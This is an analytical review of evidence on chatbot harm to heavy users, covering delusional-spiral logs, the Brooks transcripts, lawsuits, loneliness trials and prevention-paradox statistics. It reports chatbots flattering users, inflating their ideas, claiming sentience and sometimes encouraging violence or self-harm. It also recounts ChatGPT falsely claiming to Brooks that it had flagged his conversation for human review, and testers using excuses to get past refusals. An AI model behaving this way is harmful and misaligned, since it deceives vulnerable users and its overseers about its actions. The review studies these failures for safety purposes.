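Many of the severe cases involved long conversations. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, in conversations of 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Some conversations with severely vulnerable users ran past 300 exchanges. This fits the idea that serious problems occur in long use, but the researchers do not give rates by conversation length. A long conversation also gives a classifier more evidence of a problem that may have been there from the start.

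The most important limitation is that the researchers read each conversation in isolation. At a rate of 0.076%, about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations have severe reality distortion potential. These could come from 1,140 people with one each, or 114 people with ten each.

Across a whole platform, the same number of severe conversations could involve very different numbers of users. If users averaged ten conversations a week, up to 0.76% of them could have a severe one in any week. If the severe conversations instead came from people who had 50 severe ones each, only about 0.015% of users would be affected. The first case would call for improving the model generally, while in the second, detecting and helping a small group might be more useful. OpenAI's estimates of distress at least count users as well as messages, but Sharma and colleagues' figures don't show which case is true.

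Reading conversations separately can also hide a problem completely. Someone might start a new thread every evening to ask whether a colleague's remark was a coded insult. Each conversation could look mild, but anyone who saw thirty in a row would be worried. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues call for research that follows people across sessions.

### Studies that follow the same people

Anthropic can already tell when two conversations come from the same user. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. More than a third of the sample was therefore additional conversations from users already in it.

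This filter stops heavy users from dominating the results, which makes sense for a study of what people typically ask. But it also removes the repetition that would identify people who repeatedly return with the same problem. The researchers found sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree too readily, in 25% of conversations about relationships. They did not report whether the same users received sycophantic replies repeatedly.

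Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, kept users' repeated conversations, analysing 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They picked about 250 people who had used Copilot on one day, 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to 50 or more days, whereas a simple random sample would have contained mostly people who came once or twice.

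From the beginning, the most active users wrote more complex messages and used Copilot more for professional and creative work than other users did. Individual users changed little over the six months, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. If this holds for other chatbots, a tester cannot learn how heavy users behave by recruiting light users and waiting for them to change.

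These findings may not apply to emotional use. Hicke and Tomlinson measured heavy use in days, on a product that people mostly used to look things up, and they did not measure harm. Small talk was rarer among their most active users than among their least active. But in the ChatGPT trial, small talk made up a larger share of conversation among heavier users who could choose their own topics. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that averages can hide changes in opposite directions. A few people could become much more attached to a chatbot without affecting the average.

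Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained much longer histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT* by asking users for them. European data protection law lets people request the data that companies hold about them. Three hundred people from five countries requested their ChatGPT histories this way and donated them to the study. The histories contain 138,231 conversations between December 2022 and January 2026, an average of about 460 per person.

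A language model sorted each turn by whether the person was treating ChatGPT as an adviser, an assistant or a companion. The share of participants who used it as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Companion conversations also grew longer, until they were about as long as the others. Some of the increase may come from new users, since participants did not all start using ChatGPT at the same time.

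The published averages suggest that the heaviest writers were more likely to use ChatGPT as a companion. Companion turns made up 14.2% of all turns in the data, but only 5.7% of the average participant's turns in May 2024 and 9.1% in mid-2025. Heavy writers count for more in the overall figure, so it would be higher than the average person's share if heavy writers had a larger share of companion turns. However, the labels matched human judgement only 72% of the time.

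The study required participants to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes light users. It may also miss people at the other extreme, since someone whose history contained months of suicidal thoughts might well refuse to share it for a few dollars. The study can show how some committed users changed, but not how common those changes are.

Public data is a poor substitute. WildChat, which researchers have used to build benchmarks, is a large collection of conversations from people who used a free chatbot in exchange for sharing their chats. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its topics and tasks resembled those of Copilot's most active users. But according to Karnam and colleagues, its conversations average 1.7 turns, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories, and about 95% of its users have a single conversation. WildChat identifies people by IP address, so some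 of these users may be the same person on different networks. Either way, a benchmark built from it would contain many tasks typical of heavy users but few long conversations or long user histories.

### What logs can and cannot measure

Chatbot logs can show how long people talk, what they talk about, what the model replies and, if researchers link conversations by user, how all of this changes over months. Researchers can tell from the logs whether someone has slept, stopped seeing friends or received a diagnosis only if the person mentions it.

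Researchers can fill some of these gaps by combining logs with other data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, grouped users by their scores on standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness. Researchers can then compare how a chatbot responds to people at different levels of risk, even if those people never mention their symptoms. For *The New Shape of Search* (2026), researchers linked people's chatbot sessions to their web browsing, with their consent and without reading the conversations. In principle, a similar study could examine whether people visit a crisis service's website after talking to a chatbot about suicide. The researchers warn, however, that the combined data is more sensitive than either source alone.

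Privacy protections also make it harder to study the rarest cases. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how outside researchers can study Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights, the tool introduced in the Clio paper. Researchers write questions for Claude to answer about each conversation, but they receive only totals and group summaries. The tool drops any group with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. This helps prevent anyone from being identified, but a harmful pattern affecting only a few people could be missing from the results.

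Each study also uses a new random sample, and Anthropic does not currently support research that follows users over time. Even its own staff may find that the history they need no longer exists. Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated to study trends over a year, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a shorter time.

The models used to analyze the logs also introduce errors. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where nothing went wrong. Karnam and colleagues could not label conversations that exceeded their model's input limit. They lost fewer than 250 of 138,231 conversations to this limit and to formatting errors. That hardly affects the averages, but the lost conversations included some of the longest in the data.

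Usage logs don't show why a person stopped writing to a chatbot. The person may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

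## What the chat logs of harmed users show

Platform-wide studies search millions of users for the few in trouble, but researchers can also start with people who say a chatbot harmed them and read their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 19 people, whose logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The logs show in detail how a person and a chatbot can build up a delusion together, but not how often this happens, because the study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as much and came to no harm.

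### How the researchers chose and labelled the logs

Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists had investigated some cases and confirmed events described in the chats. But the researchers had no medical records, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

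That exclusion probably removed a lot of other harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) rates delusions as present in only 102 of its 185 first- and second-hand reports. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot without losing touch with reality would not appear among the 19.

After reading the logs, Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might contain, such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be conscious. A Gemini 3 model then read each message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a match for most codes, but required at least 9 for codes about harm.

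To check the model's labels, three researchers independently judged each of 560 messages. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority of the humans, and 0.613 among the humans themselves, so the model agreed with the humans almost as much as they agreed with each other.

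The model missed only 8 of the 191 messages that most humans considered a match, but it wrongly flagged 116 others. In the half of the check that used randomly chosen messages, it flagged 49 and the humans flagged 25. Many of the study's frequencies are therefore probably too high, and some codes are much less reliable than others.

| Code | Average share of messages | Flags that most human raters confirmed |
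|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |

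The figure for claims of sentience is among the most trustworthy, but the figure for grand significance may be several times too high. The shares are averages across participants, so each person counts equally and the three people who account for 57% of all the messages don't dominate the results.

### How the episodes unfolded

Many episodes began with an ordinary task. One person was writing a screenplay and had the chatbot play a recurring character, then developed romantic feelings after the chatbot wrote love letters. Another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Nine of the 19 logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved the belief that the AI was sentient.

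*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with nine people. Participants often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a theory. Some then publicised their work or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money. Many of Moore's participants also gave interviews, so the interviews largely cover the same cases. Morrin and colleagues found the same progression in some of 17 cases they collected from news articles, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

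Moore and colleagues often saw the chatbot restate a user's idea in grander terms and then tell the user how important it was. If the user accepted the grander version, the next exchange started from there. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether users and chatbots affected each other's delusional messages. A statistical model with effects in both directions fitted the logs far better than one that left out the chatbot's effect on the user.

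This counts against the idea that the chatbots only echoed what people already believed. It is weaker evidence that the chatbots caused the delusions, since someone whose illness is getting worse for other reasons might also write more delusional messages after each delusional reply.

Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot's odds of doing the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and its odds of claiming to be sentient were 3.9 times the baseline. The baseline covers every kind of conversation, including ones about work, so part of the increase arises because romantic messages cluster together.

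The researchers also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. For each code, they fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message matches the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed).

Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining lengths, which for romantic messages was above 2.

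The equation can't establish whether romance keeps people talking, because it compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A romantic message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages left, while a recipe question halfway through a 10-message conversation has five, but the first conversation was already about 100 times as long when the message was sent. The result therefore mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. Romance may lengthen conversations, or people may become romantic only after talking for a long time. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

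### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal or about self-harm, and 82 of 133 as violent toward others. The study then measured what the chatbot did within the next three messages. The chatbot could respond in more than one way, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

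| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Chatbots in these logs encouraged or facilitated violence about twice as often as they discouraged it (33.3% of cases versus 16.7%), according to both the paper's chart and Moore and colleagues' own summary. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement instead. It seems to count the same thing as the 33.3%, so it is almost certainly the discouragement figure in the wrong place.

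Even the 33.3% is uncertain, because the researchers checked all the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the replies. In the 560-message check, humans confirmed only three of ten flags for facilitating violence and three of ten for facilitating self-harm. If the same share were correct here, the 33.3% would fall to about 10%, and the 9.9% (about seven messages) would fall to about 3%. The real drop is probably smaller, because the ten checked flags came from anywhere in the logs, and a flag is more likely to be correct just after someone has threatened to kill.

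The percentages are also based on very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" in an interview for Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

Some individual replies are alarming regardless of how common such replies are. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

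### Short conversations and enormous ones

The median conversation in these logs had 14 messages, or about seven turns. The mean was about 82 because a few conversations were very long, including one with 5,067 messages.

Half of these people's conversations were therefore no longer than those in existing multi-turn benchmarks, which usually run three to ten turns. A tester who picked one of the 4,761 at random could easily get a short chat and see nothing unusual. The participants' longest conversations, one from each, together contain only about 6% of all the messages, and the shorter half of the conversations contains at most 9%. The remaining messages, at least 85% of the total, come from the other conversations, many of which are probably dozens or hundreds of messages long.

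A short conversation could also be part of a long relationship with the chatbot. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into one new conversation after another.

For twelve of the fourteen participants who shared more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of their history, and in four cases it came in the first 6%. Testers would therefore get the order wrong for most of these people if they assumed that the longest conversation comes after months of gradual escalation.

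A user's daily average could also be misleading. Among the 11 participants whose logs had dates, the heaviest user exchanged about 208 messages a day over 583 days, counting both the user's and the chatbot's. The lightest user exchanged about six a day over 882 days, which is close to the average for ChatGPT users, but had one conversation of 1,054 messages.

The logs are incomplete in ways that affect these figures. Five people supplied just one conversation each, and some participants probably had other conversations they did not share. When a user had edited a message or asked for a new reply, the researchers kept only one version of what followed. They also removed hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can influence a chatbot's replies.

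### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who spiralled into paranoia over about three weeks, let former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler study his entire exchange with ChatGPT. The transcripts contain more than a million words, more than the seven Harry Potter books combined, according to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). Nolan, who covered the analysis for Fortune, puts the total time at 300 hours. Over three to four weeks, that is 11 to 14 hours a day.

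ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and critical weaknesses in the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. He eventually stopped believing these claims with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini.

Brooks then told ChatGPT that someone had to report its behaviour to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation, and later said it had submitted several critical flags for human review. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no way to start a review and could not see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature.

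Brooks himself wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering his full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. When he wrote back that they had misunderstood, he received a general message about AI errors. A developer that relied on complaints to find harmed heavy users could have missed Brooks, even though he complained repeatedly and clearly.

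Adler also ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming that he was unique. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had the tools to detect this behavior but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI responded that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

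A simple rule, such as reviewing any account where most replies in a day trigger these classifiers, would probably have caught Brooks early. It might also flag people who are doing fine, such as a programmer who gets agreement in nearly every reply because their code keeps working. Phang and colleagues, who used such classifiers in their own study, call them efficient but imperfect. OpenAI would need to know how often the classifiers flag such people to judge whether the rule would work across ChatGPT and to set a sensible threshold.

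### What a lawsuit can establish

Lawsuits are another source of chat logs, because plaintiffs quote them as evidence. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI over alleged harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes.

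OpenAI's records could confirm or refute that count. Showing that the person was manic would require medical evidence, and showing that ChatGPT made the mania worse would be harder still. People in a manic episode often sleep very little and talk almost without stopping, so the messages might be a symptom of the episode, or they might have prolonged it by giving the person a reason to stay awake. A complaint alone cannot settle this, because it is one side's account and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote.

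### What a sample chosen for harm can show

Moore and colleagues selected people because something had gone wrong, which statisticians call selection on the outcome. This is a good way to learn how a rare failure happens, because a random sample of 19 chatbot users would probably contain no delusional spirals, and testers need real examples to know what to look for. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, have already built a test from 18 of these people's conversations.

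But such a sample gives the share of harmed people who had some experience, when a developer usually needs the share of people with that experience who come to harm. Romantic messages illustrate the difference. About 79% of the participants sent at least five. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 heavy users develops a severe delusion, and that 5% of the others also send that many romantic messages. The chance that a heavy user who sends them develops a delusion is then

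(0.79 × 0.0001) / (0.79 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0016,

or about one in 630. That is a sixteenfold increase in risk, but more than 99.8% of the people a developer flagged this way would be fine. If 79% of the unharmed users sent such messages too, they would not be a warning sign at all. The 19 logs can't distinguish between these cases.

The same applies to sycophancy, which the researchers found in more than 70% of chatbot messages. Their definition includes restating what the user said, which chatbots often do in harmless conversations. Also, most of the messages whose model the researchers knew came from GPT-4o, which was known for flattery and which OpenAI has since withdrawn. An unharmed person who used GPT-4o in the same months might have received nearly as much praise.

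Causation is hard to establish even in a single well-documented case. Brooks had no history of mental illness, which makes it more plausible that ChatGPT played a large part. But clinicians who spoke to Time caution that people with no diagnosis may still have unnoticed risk factors. The transcript of Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT can't show how he would have spent that month without it.

A study like this favours people who recovered or whose families came forward, because someone who still believes that their chatbot is a conscious prophet is unlikely to volunteer for research on chatbot harm. It probably favours very heavy users too. A million-word transcript attracts journalists and gives researchers plenty to analyse, while a person who came to harm after 20 messages may never connect it with the chatbot. Almost all of the 19 had at least one conversation of several hundred messages,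 but this selection could produce that pattern even if light users came to harm just as often.

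## Whether severe harm is concentrated among the heaviest users

The logs of the 19 harmed users cannot settle premise 2, that severe harm is concentrated among the heaviest users. The premise often combines three separate claims:

- Each heavy user faces a higher risk of severe harm than each light user.
- Heavy users account for most of the cases.
- Heavy use causes the harm.

Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the others. Someone deciding whether to spend less time with a chatbot needs to know whether the time itself causes harm. A developer choosing whom to include in a safety test mainly needs to know which users account for the cases and how high the risk is for each person.

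### Higher risk does not mean most of the cases

Suppose heavy users make up a fraction *f* of all users, and each has *r* times the risk of everyone else. Their share of all cases is then

*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

If the heaviest users make up a fraction *f* of all users and each has *r* times the risk of other users, they account for more than half of cases only if *r* is greater than (1 − *f*)/*f*. That threshold is 99 for the heaviest 1% of users and 9 for the heaviest 10%.

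| Risk compared with other users | Share of cases if heavy users are 1% | Share of cases if heavy users are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3% | 25% |
| 9 times | 8% | 50% |
| 30 times | 23% | 77% |
| 99 times | 50% | 92% |
| 300 times | 75% | 97% |

Even if the heaviest 1% of users had thirty times the risk of other users, 77% of the cases of severe harm would occur among those other users. A safety test that covered only the heaviest 1% would miss those cases.

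The size of *r* depends on how quickly risk grows with use. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000 users, the ten heaviest send 53% of the messages. If every message carries the same small risk, those ten people also account for 53% of the cases. Their share is much lower if risk grows more slowly than the number of messages, and much higher if it grows more quickly.

| How a user's risk grows | Heavy users' share of cases |
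|---|---|
| With the square root of their messages | 11% |
| In proportion to their messages | 53% |
| With their messages to the power of 1.5 | 88% |

Risk could grow slowly with use if many of the heaviest users are programmers who are unlikely to be hurt by a bad reply. It could grow quickly if the model's behavior drifts in long conversations, or if lost sleep builds up over weeks.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the heaviest 1% of users made up half of that group, 3.5% of those heavy users would show such signs in a given week, compared with 0.035% of everyone else. Such a concentration is possible, but the estimates do not separate heavy users from light ones. OpenAI could make the comparison with its own records, as long as it corrected for the extra false alarms that heavy users generate.

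### The prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in the 1980s that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Women aged 40 and over had about fifteen times the risk of younger mothers, but they had only about 1% of all births and 13% of the babies with the condition. Women under 30 had the lowest individual risk but about half the cases, because they had most of the babies.

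As a result, a measure that prevents many cases across a population may offer very little to each person who takes part, since most would have been fine anyway. Rose called this the "prevention paradox". Researchers now also use the name for the pattern of cases itself.

Alcohol is the best-studied example. *Distributions of alcohol use and alcohol-caused death and disability in Canada* (Sherk, Churchill and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many deaths alcohol causes at each level of drinking. Among men, the top 10% of drinkers consumed 45.9% of the alcohol and accounted for 44.7% of alcohol-caused deaths. Among women, the figures were 47.1% and 46.9%. By the formula above, the heaviest drinkers had about seven or eight times other drinkers' risk of dying from alcohol, just under the threshold of nine.

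Among men, the most deaths occurred at an average of about 25 grams of alcohol a day, which is less than two Canadian standard drinks, and few of those men would have considered themselves heavy drinkers.

These figures come from a model that combines surveys, sales data and published estimates of risk. But Sherk and colleagues also cite a Finnish study that linked survey answers to hospital and death records. In that study, the 90% of men who drank least accounted for about 64% of the deaths caused by alcohol.

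The result depends on how researchers define heavy drinking and harm. When Sherk and colleagues counted years of healthy life lost instead of deaths, the top 10% of men accounted for 50.2% of the total. An earlier Canadian study found that the 12% of people who drank more than the national guidelines advised accounted for 62% of the deaths. Whether heavy users have "most" of the harm can therefore depend on a fairly small choice of definition.

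Chatbots may not follow the same pattern as alcohol. The paradox fails when risk rises steeply enough with use, and it is also less likely when use is very uneven. Chatbot use seems to be more uneven than drinking. The heaviest 30% of male drinkers in Canada consume about 77% of the alcohol that men drink, while the heaviest quarter of young people in the parental monitoring data accounted for at least 88% of the time spent on AI apps. If risk were proportional to use in both cases, harm from chatbots would be more concentrated than harm from alcohol.

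Alcohol research also shows the limits of ranking people by average use. O'Dwyer, Mongan and colleagues (2019), in *Drinking patterns and the distribution of alcohol-related harms in Ireland*, compared dependent drinkers, low-risk drinkers, and people who binge but are not dependent. According to the Health Research Board's *New HRB study examines alcohol-related harms in Ireland* (2019), low- and moderate-risk drinkers accounted for most of the harm, and those who sometimes binged accounted for a particularly large share.

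A chatbot user can have the equivalent of a binge. One harmed user had a low daily average but one conversation of 1,054 messages.

### Gambling and the most valuable customers

Online gambling depends much more on a small number of customers than alcohol does. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed a year of transactions from about 140,000 British accounts. The top 10% of gamblers supplied 79% of the revenue and the top 5% supplied just over two-thirds, according to Vixio's *UK Study Affirms Online Gambling Dependence On High-Rollers*.

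The concentration of gambling losses varies by product. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) studied the records of 39,995 Norwegian customers across 14 games. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone loses the same amount and approaches 1 when one person accounts for all the losses. The coefficient ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 across the games. Chatbot products may differ just as much, so a figure for a general assistant may be a poor guide to a companion app.

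Heavy spending and harm overlap only partly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a survey in which the 4.2% of gamblers who spent the most accounted for half of all spending and included 46% of the people with a gambling problem. These figures imply that the top spenders were about nineteen times as likely as other gamblers to have a problem, but most problem gamblers were outside this group.

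Only 29% of the top spenders had a gambling problem, so a researcher who interviewed them to study addiction would mostly meet people who were not addicted.

*Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, another systematic review, reports that lower-risk gamblers experienced most of the harms by simple count, but that the most severe harms were more common among problem gamblers. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* describes a dispute over the threshold for what counts as harm. The many people who gamble a little will account for most of the harm if an evening of regret counts, but probably not if only bankruptcy does.

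This gives some reason to expect suicide, psychosis and disabling dependence to be more concentrated among heavy chatbot users than milder problems are. But it isn't conclusive, because alcohol deaths are spread widely among drinkers even though death is the most severe harm.

### Studies of loneliness

Researchers have not measured how the risk of severe harm varies with how much people use chatbots. They have studied loneliness instead, because it is common enough to measure in a few hundred people. The results do not support a simple link between loneliness and hours of use.

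Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to stop for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than thirty AI services. All participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). The two-week group also had more in-person contact, and some people in it asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break ended, but the researchers found no significant effect on people's emotional state or overall well-being.

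The effect of giving up AI on loneliness did not detectably depend on how much time people normally spent with it each day (p = 0.965). If hours of use were what made people lonely, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts (p = 0.021).

This is evidence against a simple link between daily hours and loneliness, but it doesn't rule one out. The published estimate and p-value imply a margin of error of roughly ±0.1 per unit of daily time on the study's scale, about the size of the average effect. Participants also reported their own daily time, and many people misjudge how many minutes they spend on an app. They probably remember more accurately when they opened an account.

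Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned the break but not account age, so the result for account age may reflect other differences between early and later ChatGPT users. Still, it suggests that months of use may be a better measure than minutes a day for some kinds of harm. If so, a test for those harms that selected heavy users only by daily time would pick the wrong people.

The study also provides little evidence about the users of most concern. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Everyone in the study had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that someone who felt a chatbot was their only friend might well have refused.

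*Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025; first posted in 2024) comes closer to the heaviest users, with a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness, but the correlation was only 0.101, so session length accounted for about 1% of the variation in loneliness between people. How often people used the chatbot was not significantly correlated with loneliness. After the researchers adjusted for personality, social network and other factors, session length was not a significant direct predictor of loneliness either (p = 0.126).

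One of those other factors was problematic use. People with longer sessions had more of it, and people with more of it were lonelier. If long sessions lead to problematic use, which then leads to loneliness, adjusting for problematic use removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The lack of a direct link therefore does not mean that session length is harmless.

The survey gives stronger evidence of how much heavy users differ from one another. Liu and colleagues sorted participants with similar characteristics into seven groups. One group, about 18% of the sample, had high usage and high problematic use but below-average loneliness, and its members reported that the chatbot had improved their social lives. Another group, about 15% of the sample, used chatbots an average amount but was very lonely. A developer who looked only at hours of use would worry about the first group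 and overlook the second.

But hardly any of the participants were extremely heavy users. Only 1.28%, or about five people, reported sessions of more than four hours, whereas Allan Brooks averaged 11 to 14 hours a day.

Loneliness is a weak proxy for severe harm because it is common and usually changes by small amounts, while psychosis and suicide are rare and may develop in other ways. If 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random sample of 625 would include fewer than one such person on average. Even a perfectly run trial of that size could not measure whether the risk of psychosis rises with use.

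Loneliness can even decrease while severe harm increases. A woman who believes that a conscious being in her phone loves her may feel less lonely than she has in years, while she stops seeing her friends and loses touch with reality. Her score on a loneliness questionnaire would improve. Still, Liu and colleagues cite research linking chronic loneliness to a 26–29% higher risk of death, so a small effect on loneliness among hundreds of millions of people could matter a great deal, though it would be a different problem from the one premise 2 describes.

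### Harm that needs only a few messages

Some unsafe replies don't require long use. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and sent 20 prepared prompts from each. Within two minutes of registration, ChatGPT gave one advice about self-harm and another a plan for getting drunk. It wrote suicide notes after 72 minutes.

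The researchers also sent all 60 prompts to the model 20 times each, without using the teenagers' accounts. They judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful.

These tests show that a new user could receive a dangerous reply almost immediately, but not how often real teenagers did. The researchers wrote the prompts to probe for failures, and when ChatGPT refused, they tried again with an excuse, such as saying the request was for a presentation. The times depend partly on the order of the prompts. The model tested was GPT-4o, so the 53% is not a guide to current models.

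The tests still show that kinds of harm differ in how much chatbot use they take to develop. A single reply could harm someone who is already suicidal, and very many people might ask once. Light users could easily account for most cases of this kind, even if each heavy user faces a higher risk. A shared delusion usually takes much longer to build. Dependent people will be heavy users almost by definition, because dependence includes spending too much time with the chatbot.

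Heavy users receive more replies, so it is quite plausible that each of them faces a higher risk of most kinds of harm. It is also plausible that they account for most cases of delusions and dependence, but much less plausible that they account for most cases of suicide and self-harm. A developer would be unwise to use the same definition of "most at risk" for all these harms.

Anthropic reports that potentially disempowering exchanges with Claude most often involve people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotional decisions. The study did not link conversations by user, so it is unclear whether these people came back for months or asked several times in one evening.

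### When distress comes first

Even if severe harm is concentrated among heavy users, heavy use might not be the cause. People already in distress may use a chatbot heavily because they can't sleep, have no one to call or can't afford a therapist. A third event can also cause both the distress and the heavy use. For example, a man who loses his job may become depressed and, with more free time, start talking to a chatbot for six hours a day. His use and his depression would rise together even if the chatbot had no effect on him.

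Liu and colleagues found that people who used companion chatbots more tended to have smaller social networks, and they acknowledge that either could have led to the other. The OpenAI and MIT trial has the same problem when it compares participants grouped into tenths by how much they used the chatbot.

Research on gambling shows how misleading such a pattern can be. Problem gambling is common among people who gamble online. This could be because online gambling is more addictive or, as Forrest and McHale point out, because people who already have a problem are especially attracted to it. They describe one study that tried to separate these explanations statistically and concluded that online gambling was safer than offline gambling, though the question remains controversial.

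Defenders of premise 2 can reply that safety testers need to know where harm occurs, even if use did not cause it. A town puts lifeguards on the beach where people drown, even though the drownings may happen there because weak swimmers choose that beach. Similarly, if people in crisis spend long nights talking to a chatbot, the developer should test how it replies after 200 messages, whatever led them to use it.

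This reply is convincing about testing, provided the model's responses make some difference to what happens. If a person's illness would take the same course whatever the chatbot wrote, a model that scored better on the test would not help them. Nobody knows how often that is true, but a response that encourages someone to call a friend could plausibly help even if the chatbot played no part in making them ill.

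How to respond to heavy use depends on its cause. A daily time limit would help if long hours with a chatbot make people worse, but if people spend long hours because they are already distressed, a limit might only send them to another chatbot or leave them alone with their thoughts.

### People who leave coding agents unchecked

Heavy use can also cause harm unrelated to mental health. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files and run commands, so it can delete a database. The people most at risk might be those who give it the most work and check that work least.

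Claude Code users are very heavy users by time, averaging 20 hours a week with the tool according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The heaviest user among the young people in the parental monitoring data spent about as long on AI apps, although the agent may have been working alone for some of the Claude Code users' 20 hours.

People check individual actions less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for something to go wrong.

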